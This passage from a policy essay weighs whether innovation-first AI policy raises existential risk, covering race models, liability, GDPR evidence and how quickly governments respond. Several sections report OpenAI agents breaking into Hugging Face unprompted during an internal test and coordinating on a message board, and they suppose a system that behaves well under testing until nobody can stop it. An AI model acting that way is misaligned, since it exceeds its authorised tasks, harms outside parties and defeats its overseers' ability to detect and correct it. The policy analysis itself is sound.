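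Sacks suggested that the two companies could solve the problem of going first by agreeing not to build superintelligence. If they are as far ahead as he claims, a pact between them would cover most of the frontier. However, an agreement between the two largest competitors to hold back their products is a central concern of antitrust law. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges some joint ventures and standard-setting case by case, and that even the meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns. Without enforcement, each company would also be tempted to break the pact, especially when new models stay hidden for months.

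Some experts think modest cooperation would be enough. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, which they would own jointly and use to police one another. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety. Another participant had seen the same competitive pressures in the car and chemical industries and expected them to be stronger in AI, because the winner may take everything.

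Liability is a weaker check on existential risk than on ordinary accidents. A company that expects to pay for a cyberattack has a reason to prevent it, and some of the same precautions might prevent something worse. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has adopted strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. These are separate from the AI liability directive that the European Commission withdrew. But after an existential catastrophe there may be no courts to make a company pay. In Tan's model, liability removes the suicide region only when it reaches twice each player's loss from ruin. Tan argues that the prospect of liability could still deter a company beforehand, but it can do so only if the company expects somebody to collect the damages.

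### Whether the pauses refute the premise

Premise 2 claims that developers provide too few safeguards, so showing that they provide some does not refute it. To refute it, a company would have to give up a real commercial advantage, for as long as a danger lasted, because of a fault that its customers and the courts would never have punished. The August pauses are weaker evidence against the premise than the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because they lasted a few weeks and followed a public break-in at another company, whereas OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use Astra. But businesses might refuse to buy a model that strays from its authorised tasks, so OpenAI's decision fits Sacks's account as well as a sacrifice for safety.

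The pauses therefore limit the premise but do not refute it. Companies will slow down for a visible danger, at least for a time and when they are ahead. There is less reason to expect this when a rival is close or when only the developer can see the fault.

It is harder to prove that competition is the cause. OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack may be due as much to carelessness as to competition, since switching on software it already had would presumably have cost little. Anthropic's change of policy in February is better evidence, because the company tied its caution to the position of its competitors. Together with the models, this makes premise 2 more likely than not. Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall, which limits any estimate of *a*, the risk that the forgone rules would have removed, because rules that only make up the shortfall cannot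 remove more risk than the shortfall creates.

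## Whether safety rules reduce the risk, and what they cost in innovation

Premise 3 is that public rules could make up some of the shortfall in safeguards, and that innovation-first policy forgoes those rules. The first claim is false if rules leave developers' behaviour unchanged or make it worse. The second is false if a government can adopt the useful rules without slowing innovation. Losing some innovation to rules doesn't directly refute the premise, which concerns only risk. But a government has to weigh that loss, and some of the lost inventions might have protected people.

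### When developers need a rule

Developers are sometimes careful without a rule, and a rule can do harm where the danger is small. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers over many rounds. Each round brings a small payment, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*. A developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

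Suppose the prize is near enough to outweigh everything earned on the way. Two careful developers then earn *B*/2 each. Two reckless ones also share the prize but reach it sooner, so in the same time each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/2 on average. When a reckless developer meets a careful one, it earns (1 − *p*)*sB* and the careful one earns nothing. Two conditions follow:

- Developers as a group do better by being careful if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
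- Careful behaviour spreads without a rule if it earns more against an even mix of opponents, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is so great that developers take precautions anyway. Below 33%, a rule would only hold back useful work. Between the limits, developers race even though they would all earn more by being careful, so they need a rule. More competitors raise the upper limit and widen this range. When the prize is far away, developers can be so careful that they reduce their joint earnings, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging them to take risks.

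The lower limit of 33% is far too high for an existential danger, because the model counts only what developers lose. Suppose each disaster also harms outsiders by *D* times what the developer stood to win. Recklessness then benefits society only if *p* is below (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *D*), which is about 0.03% when *s* = 1.5 and *D* = 1,000. Developers who ignore outsiders still become careful only when *p* is above 78%, so a rule would help whenever *p* is between those two limits. The model is a good argument against regulating every AI product in the same way, but a weak one against regulating products that could cause a catastrophe.

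But nobody knows *p* in advance. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises later models that compare two kinds of penalty. Penalising all reckless developers reduces dangerous behaviour but also blocks harmless innovation. Penalising only developers that break a pledge to be careful largely avoids this problem. The White House Accord includes such a pledge but no penalty for breaking it. Even with a penalty, this approach would be a risky way to handle existential dangers, because a single developer that refused to sign could cause the disaster.

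### A weak rule that lowers safety

A rule can also make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product in turn. A generalist trains a basic AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement is more expensive than the last.

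Let *x* be the safety that the generalist provides and *y* the safety of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally and the other constants are 1, the generalist earns *y*/2 − *x*² and the specialist earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². The formulas of Laufer and colleagues then give these results:

| Rule | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
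|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway and still makes a tiny profit. The product's safety then falls to 0.49. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, there is always a standard for the specialist alone that reduces safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A standard above the level the companies would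 have reached without a rule cannot make the product less safe.

In the last row of the table, a rule on both companies doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. The companies couldn't get this result through a private agreement, because the specialist acts last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed to. The rule enforces a bargain that both companies want, which is another reason a company's request for regulation can be sincere.

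California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European duties on models with systemic risk all apply to the generalist, so they should not backfire in this way. Proposals to regulate only the uses of AI are more likely to. But the economic model assumes that customers pay for safety and that officials can measure it exactly. Customers may well pay for a chatbot that gives sound medical advice, but few would pay extra for a slightly lower chance of human extinction. The economic model also doesn't apply when a developer uses its own system internally, because there is no specialist to take over the work.

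### What regulation has cost innovators

The most-cited evidence that technology rules suppress innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, adds that European apps became less intrusive, which suggests that the law achieved some of its purpose.

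Much of the fall in Play Store apps attributed to the GDPR may have had another cause. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, point out that Google began its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law and had no similar collapse. Less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue came from Europe, which makes it harder to believe that a European law removed a third of its apps. Kollnig and Binns don't deny that the GDPR harmed some developers, but they argue that these data can't show how many.

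*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of empirical research on the GDPR, cites a study that found a 12% fall in page views and online sales after the law took effect. If the figure is right, that is a real cost. But the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many websites and apps depend on for advertising income, whereas a duty to test a frontier model doesn't take away its developer's source of revenue.

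Better evidence on how rules affect invention comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees face extra labour regulations, such as having to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the threshold innovate less, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. Their innovation also increased less when demand grew in their export markets. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulations act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

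The loss was confined to incremental patents, because a firm that expected to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to try for a large breakthrough. If frontier AI followed the same pattern, rules would hold back few major advances, but they would also do little to slow the ones that might be dangerous. However, Aghion and colleagues note that an earlier comparison across countries found the opposite, with job protection reducing radical but not incremental innovation.

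Frontier AI laws also have thresholds. A company with $480 million in yearly revenue might hesitate to grow past $500 million, where SB 53's heaviest duties begin. The leading developers already earn far more than that, so the deterrent to growth seen in France would mainly affect their smaller competitors.

Frontier rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect in the same way, so the available evidence is about what the rules contain. As *Radical Optionality* explains, California mainly requires developers to publish the kind of safety plan they already published voluntarily. Under the European code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, developers write more detailed reports on each model. Both probably cost far less than the GDPR did, though compliance costs would also be low if the rules changed little.

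### Proposals that would cost little

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can reduce the risk without much effect on innovation. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

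They also want rules that officials can update quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced R1 system. A regulator could have changed the threshold without waiting for the legislature to pass a new law.

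The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from similar doubts about regulation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend only measures that would impose little burden or be useful even if automated AI research proved harmless. The measures must also target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Companies would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but could decide what to publish about the science. If the danger passed an agreed threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing models. Fist and colleagues are not certain that this shift would do more good than harm, but they want it to be possible.

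In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball proposes that private organisations inspect the largest developers and check their safety claims. Ball, who helped draft America's AI Action Plan, prefers this to a licensing agency because he doubts that one body could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology. Private inspectors can hire experts faster than governments, but somebody has to stop developers from choosing the most lenient inspector. *Radical Optionality* therefore argues that private oversight still needs a competent public office to approve inspectors and remove bad ones.

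The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many defences belong outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and fail badly if a model leaks. Resilience alone isn't enough to deal with existential risk, since nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. But it could stop a smaller disaster from growing into one, for instance by keeping hospitals and power stations working during a cyberattack.

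These proposals weaken premise 3. A government can harden its networks, hire experts and collect reports without delaying any developer, so an innovation-first policy can include all of these measures. It has to give up only rules that put safety ahead of speed, such as a power to delay a training run. Most of the proposed measures produce information, which lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. If the reports revealed a serious danger that a developer would not fix voluntarily, the government would still have to choose between speed and safety.

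### Regulatory capture and concentrated power

Even a well-designed rule may come to serve the companies it covers, which is known as regulatory capture. Han notes that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and reports over more revenue. Established developers therefore have an interest in rules that only they can afford. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* makes the broader accusation that a well-financed safety lobby promotes regulation to centralise control over AI. The article offers little evidence that the resulting rules slowed innovation, and the lobby's proposals could work whatever its motives.

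Public rules and exemptions for small companies reduce the risk of regulatory capture. The risk remains even without legislation, as the objections to the secret voluntary framework of August 2026 show.

A more serious objection is that officials could abuse their power over AI. An oppressive regime that used AI to make itself permanent would be an existential catastrophe, so any increase in that danger would offset some of the risk that safety rules remove. Ball rejects licensing partly because it would concentrate so much power in one agency. *Radical Optionality* leaves wider emergency powers out of its proposals because of this objection. Winter and Bullock cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract.

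Supporters of safety rules reply that some powers are much easier to abuse than others. An agency that can order a developer to change its model has far more ability to silence opponents than one that can only test models and read incident reports. They would also forbid officials to use AI systems that obey illegal orders. This reply works best for the weakest rules. A power to stop dangerous training needs further safeguards against abuse, such as published criteria and appeal to a court, which may take more time than an emergency allows.

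### The Armageddon argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", argue that safety measures could make the final disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so giving it to her would turn a broken ankle into a fatal fall. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
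2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. One shouldn't do something that one expects to make things worse.

Safeguards could raise existential risk by preventing an early failure that would have ended AI development. In an invented example, AI becomes powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe after ten years, and any failure after that point causes one. Some failure is certain eventually, and the first one ends AI development for good. If the chance of a failure is 20% a year, there is an 11% chance of getting through the first ten years without one, and therefore an 11% chance of an existential catastrophe. If safeguards halve the yearly chance of failure to 10%, the probability of an existential catastrophe more than triples, to 35%.

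One reply is that safeguards might improve faster than the danger grows, so failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and must be nearly perfect, whereas random mistakes are enough to cause harm. Even if safeguards kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. Another reply is that people could limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same human errors would affect these efforts, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. These are reasons to doubt that safeguards will always work, but they don't make failure certain.

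A stronger reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless, but argue that an early AI failure might prevent later ones by making people more careful.

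The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure stops developers before they reach the dangerous stage. If developers in the invented example carry on after each failure before year ten, they will reach that stage with or without the safeguards. Over the next five years, the chance of a catastrophe is then 67% without the safeguards and 41% with them. The break-in at Hugging Face led companies to pause for only a few weeks, which supports the version of the example in which developers carry on.

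Even if the argument succeeded, it would be a poor defence of innovation-first policy. It applies to safeguards that help AI become more powerful, as alignment work may do when it makes a product more useful. A rule that limits how powerful systems become reduces the harm a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might justify a ban on some kinds of AI research.

### Which rules applied before the Hugging Face attack

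OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on a model that the company never meant to release. A rule that begins when a developer launches a product would have missed most of the danger. The rules in force or under discussion in July 2026 would have applied as follows:

- **SB 53** was in force and covers internal use. It required OpenAI to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including those from models used inside the company, but left the company to choose most of its safeguards. It treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate provision on models that deceive their developers might have applied, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.
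- **The European AI Act** attaches its duties to models that a company puts on the European market. It did not clearly cover the research model. It could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, but the Commission had no power to enforce those duties until August.
- **The RAISE Act** was not yet in force.
- **Executive Order 14409** offered voluntary government access before a model's release, and officials had not finished the framework for it.
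- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, a federal bill introduced in June, would have required reports about some models used only internally, including any that had shown without prompting that they could materially speed up AI research.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, introduced in July, would have required developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally. They would also have sent the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on those risks and reported critical incidents within 72 hours.

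None of the provisions that Fist and colleagues describe in the two federal bills would have required OpenAI to monitor the agents during the test. Incident reports might have helped indirectly. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and an outside expert who read a report of it might have recognised the danger. But the company would have reported it only if its staff had understood it to be an incident.

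A more useful rule would have required developers to monitor any agents that can run code, including during internal tests. OpenAI already had suitable software, so the rule would have cost the company almost nothing. Even an innovation-first government could have adopted it, and the European Union had no clear rule of this kind either. The attack is therefore good evidence that a public rule could have improved safeguards, but weak evidence that innovation-first policy was the reason there wasn't one. The case against the policy would be stronger if OpenAI had needed three months to build the monitor, because an innovation-first government would have let it run the test without waiting, when a safety-first government could have required the delay.

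## Whether mistakes could be corrected later

Premise 4 is that correcting mistakes later may not be possible in time. That depends on whether people with the power to act get evidence of a serious danger while they can still prevent a catastrophe.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The technology has by then often become part of "the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). The result is lock-in, which means that the situation is very hard or impossible to reverse. A city could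 easily have banned cars in 1900, for example, but nobody had yet experienced the pollution from a million of them. By the time people had, many of them lived in suburbs where they needed a car to get to work.

Regulating a technology after it has spread can still work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial democracies have managed most environmental and safety risks far better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before requiring cleaner ones, but they eventually brought the pollution under control. This was possible partly because new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. Chemists understand exhaust fumes, for example, whatever engine produces them. The article cautions that late regulation works only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the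 meantime.

The article associates harder cases with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments react, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI seems to have all three features. Misalignment is a new cause of harm, a war over AI would depend on how rival states reacted, and frontier models are general-purpose by definition.

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Part of the dilemma is that a government that acts too soon may entrench a rule that doesn't work. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations. If they had passed the draft quickly, Europe would have had a long and expensive AI law that largely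 missed frontier models.

Bad rules are usually easier to undo than a catastrophe, and extinction could not be undone at all. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the European Union postponed its duties on high-risk systems before they took effect. An act of Congress is more durable than an executive order, and companies that profit from a bad law may defend it for decades, but a legislature can still repeal it. The exception is a rule that prevents its own repeal, such as one that gives a regime lasting control of AI.

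### What waiting costs

A simple example with two periods makes the disagreement more precise. A government can adopt a safety rule now, or wait one period and decide when it knows more. The rule costs *c*, mostly in lost innovation, and prevents a catastrophe if the danger is real. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *q* the chance that the evidence then comes too late, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. The expected costs are:

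Acting now: *c*

Waiting: *p*[(1 − *q*)*c* + *qL*]

If the danger isn't real, waiting causes no loss. If it is real and the evidence arrives in time, the government adopts the rule then, and the loss is *c*. If the evidence arrives too late, the loss is *L*. The table uses invented figures, with *c* = 1 and *L* = 100.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 | 1 | 2.08 |
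| *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05 | 1 | 0.595 |
| *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.2 | 1 | 0.208 |
| *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05, and a later rule costs 6 | 1 | 1.07 |
| *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, and an early rule has a 30% chance of being a bad one that costs a further 5 | 2.5 | 2.08 |

The first two rows differ only in *q*, and that difference changes the better choice. With these values of *p*, *c* and *L*, acting now is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 9%. Two people who agree on the danger and the cost of the rule can therefore disagree about whether to wait if one puts *q* at 5% and the other at 20%. The fourth row adds Collingridge's point that late control is expensive even when it succeeds, and the last row adds the risk of entrenching a bad rule.

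A loss of 100 times the cost of a rule is far too small to represent an existential catastrophe. If *L* were 10,000, acting now would be cheaper in the basic example whenever *q* was above about 0.09%. But so large a loss also gives more weight to any chance that an early rule would itself raise existential risk, for instance by helping an oppressive government. For existential risk, comparing probabilities is clearer. In this example, the forgone rule would have removed a risk of *p* × *q*, because the government adopts the rule anyway if the evidence comes in time. So *a* is two percentage points in the first row and half a point in the second.

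A government can also try to lower *q*. Suppose preparation costs 0.3 and reduces *q* from 20% to 5%. Preparing and then waiting costs 0.895 in total, less than acting now or waiting unprepared. Collingridge recommended something similar. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units of production to a few very large ones, so that no single mistake would be too hard to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that keeping a technology easy to correct is expensive because it requires monitoring and time to fix errors. If preparation cost 0.5 in the example, acting now would again have the lowest total cost.

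### What makes evidence come too late

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its parameters. When the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it had to disable both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could disable them because it had not released their parameters. Had the models been open-weight, copies would have kept running on other people's computers, where an order to Anthropic could not stop them. Open-weight release can also reveal dangers sooner, because outside researchers can study the model and may find problems that its developer missed. Their findings would help governments regulate the next model, but copies of the first would still be available.

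Economic dependence makes people reluctant to withdraw even a model that its developer still controls. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Anthropic's two models had been on the market for only a few days when the government acted, so few customers can have relied on them. The shutdown was still costly, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks. Officials would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

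Dependence matters less for training, because a government can stop a company from building its next model without taking away any that people already use. But some businesses plan around future models. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) warned companies that even the voluntary 30-day review in the June order could delay their access to new capabilities. Investors who have paid for data centres would also lose money if training stopped.

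Those investors and the AI companies can use their political influence to delay rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such groups tend to have an advantage because the benefits of an innovation are immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are often delayed and spread over everyone. The article also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure leads officials to accept optimistic estimates, and boats take too many. An AI developer that wants to release a model can likewise press officials to treat an uncertain danger as a small one.

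Industry influence has limits. The 2026 elections brought many supporters of binding rules into Congress, and some of the largest developers want regulation themselves. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But the president can still veto a strong AI law, and Wiblin doubts that Congress could override the veto at the present level of concern.

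Officials also need enough expertise to recognise a danger. The June order relied partly on the US Tech Force, a programme that began recruiting technical staff in December 2025. It had brought in only ten employees by the time Trump signed the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left unclear what resources agencies would have for testing models, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for its new clearinghouse in the next budget. Wiblin suggests that Congress ask companies under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. Companies may have this evidence long before any official sees it.

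The speed of AI progress determines how much a delay matters. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, using the time a skilled person would need for the same task. By its figures, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. If a law takes 18 months to pass, the tasks become about six times as long in the meantime at the slower rate and about 23 times as long at the faster one:

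2^(18/7) ≈ 6 and 2^(18/4) ≈ 23

By the time legislators finished a law based on evidence about agents that could do an hour's work, agents would be able to do almost a day's work, or nearly three eight-hour days' worth.

An agent is not 23 times as dangerous just because it can do tasks 23 times as long, and better safeguards could make it safer than its predecessor. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The best models had reached that limit by the spring of 2026, so these measurements cannot confirm that the faster rate has continued. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

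*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. It recommends that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. It also says that different policies can wait for different evidence. Job losses are visible in employment figures, for instance, so a government can adjust its training programmes after they begin. It can't wait in the same way to respond to loss of control if the first unmistakable evidence is a system that nobody can stop.

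### How quickly governments have responded

About 16 months passed between Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 and the executive order of 2 June 2026 that offered government reviews of new models. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown 16-fold in that time. But this gap overstates how slowly the American government responds to evidence, because the speech was not prompted by a new danger. Trump signed the order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, even though it was postponed over concerns that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). The Commerce Department issued its export controls within days of the models' launch.

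The response to July's Hugging Face attack was slower and weaker. Eleven weeks later, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Under the timetable that CNA reported in December, they will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the attack. The federal Super Intelligence Force should report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time, since it has 120 days from early October to do so (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

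Optimists can read these events as evidence that governments learn. Hayes and colleagues, advising clients of the law firm Fenwick, called the June order a significant shift from the administration's earlier innovation-first approach. The September Accord then covered a wider range of dangers. On this reading, officials who had dismissed safety in 2025 changed their minds when they saw what new models could do, and will do so again if the danger grows.

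A less favourable reading is that they respond late and without force. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that the June order let the White House "kick the can down the road". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought the administration had moved towards government scrutiny in June and then apparently away from it in September, although concern about safety was still rising.

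Officials also prepared for a different danger from the one that occurred. Under the June order, as published in the Federal Register, prosecutors were to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

Each reading fits part of the record. The American government acted quickly and forcefully when the danger resembled a familiar national security threat and came from a product it could identify, but it relied on promises when the danger was misaligned behaviour inside a laboratory. So *q* is probably lower for hacking and other misuse than for loss of control, which is the more plausible route to an existential catastrophe.

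Governments that want binding rules can also be slow. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. California's SB 53 took effect only about a year after lawmakers introduced it. If a country starts writing a law only after a frightening incident, a year or more may pass before anyone has to obey it.

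### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Regulation has often followed a disaster that was small enough to learn from. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

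An accident can serve as a warning without killing anyone. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but the public received so little radiation that *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected number of deaths at zero. Later that year, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants. The article attributes the industry's good safety record partly to several layers of protection and to the small number of plants, run by technically competent organisations. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, might copy itself and spread beyond the site where it was built.

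Even the worst disasters in these industries were limited in scale. The article describes Chernobyl as close to the worst that could happen at a civilian reactor. It killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and its radiation is likely to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Engineers and regulators elsewhere survived to study what went wrong. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do that, so premise 4 depends partly on whether smaller AI disasters would come first.

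Misuse would probably give some warning, because few attackers are highly skilled and many attacks fail. A war might come with very little warning if a government struck before its rival's AI gained a decisive advantage. Gradual disempowerment would produce evidence every year, such as falling wages and weaker unions, but perhaps no single event that forced anyone to act. Loss of control is the hardest to judge. Less capable systems are likely to misbehave before more capable ones do, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But a system that could recognise tests and understood the consequences of being caught might behave well until nobody could stop it.

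A warning prevents a catastrophe only if it comes early enough, people understand it, and the government then adopts an effective rule in time. Suppose these steps have chances of 90%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all three succeed is then about 50%, which leaves *q* at about 50%. To bring *q* down to the 9% at which waiting becomes worthwhile in the example, each step would have to be about 97% likely. If there were four warnings, each with an independent 50% chance of producing an effective rule in time, *q* would fall to about 6%. In practice the warnings would not be fully independent, because the same president might veto every bill.

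The Hugging Face attack was such a warning, and by December 2026 it had led to voluntary commitments but no new federal law. One incident can't establish *q*, but it makes a *q* below 9% hard to defend for loss of control. An optimist would have to expect several more warnings, or a much stronger response to the next one.

Some people expect governments to act only after a catastrophe. One reader of Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional cites punctuated equilibrium, the political science theory that policy changes little for long periods and then abruptly after a dramatic event. Another reader warns that reviewing models before any catastrophe would be overreach. If both are right, governments shouldn't act before a catastrophe and will have to act after one, which can work only if people survive it.

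Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack, together with the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for AI legislation. He guesses that a law strong enough to slow the race will need another shock at least as great. That shock might be an AI system that seeks power over a long period, a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure, or a pandemic. A pandemic could kill millions of people before it changed any policy.

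Waiting for a shock can also lead to bad rules. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident many legislators who know little about AI would join the debate, and that an angry public might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. So he wants experts to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. Congress had such a draft in 1938, because the bill that became the new drug law had been under discussion since 1933, four years before the elixir killed anyone.

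## The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China

Premise 5 is that innovation-first policy adds more existential risk by forgoing safety rules than it removes in other ways. Many people deny this, arguing that if safety rules slowed American developers, a Chinese company might build the most powerful AI first, which might put everyone in more danger.

### The case for staying ahead

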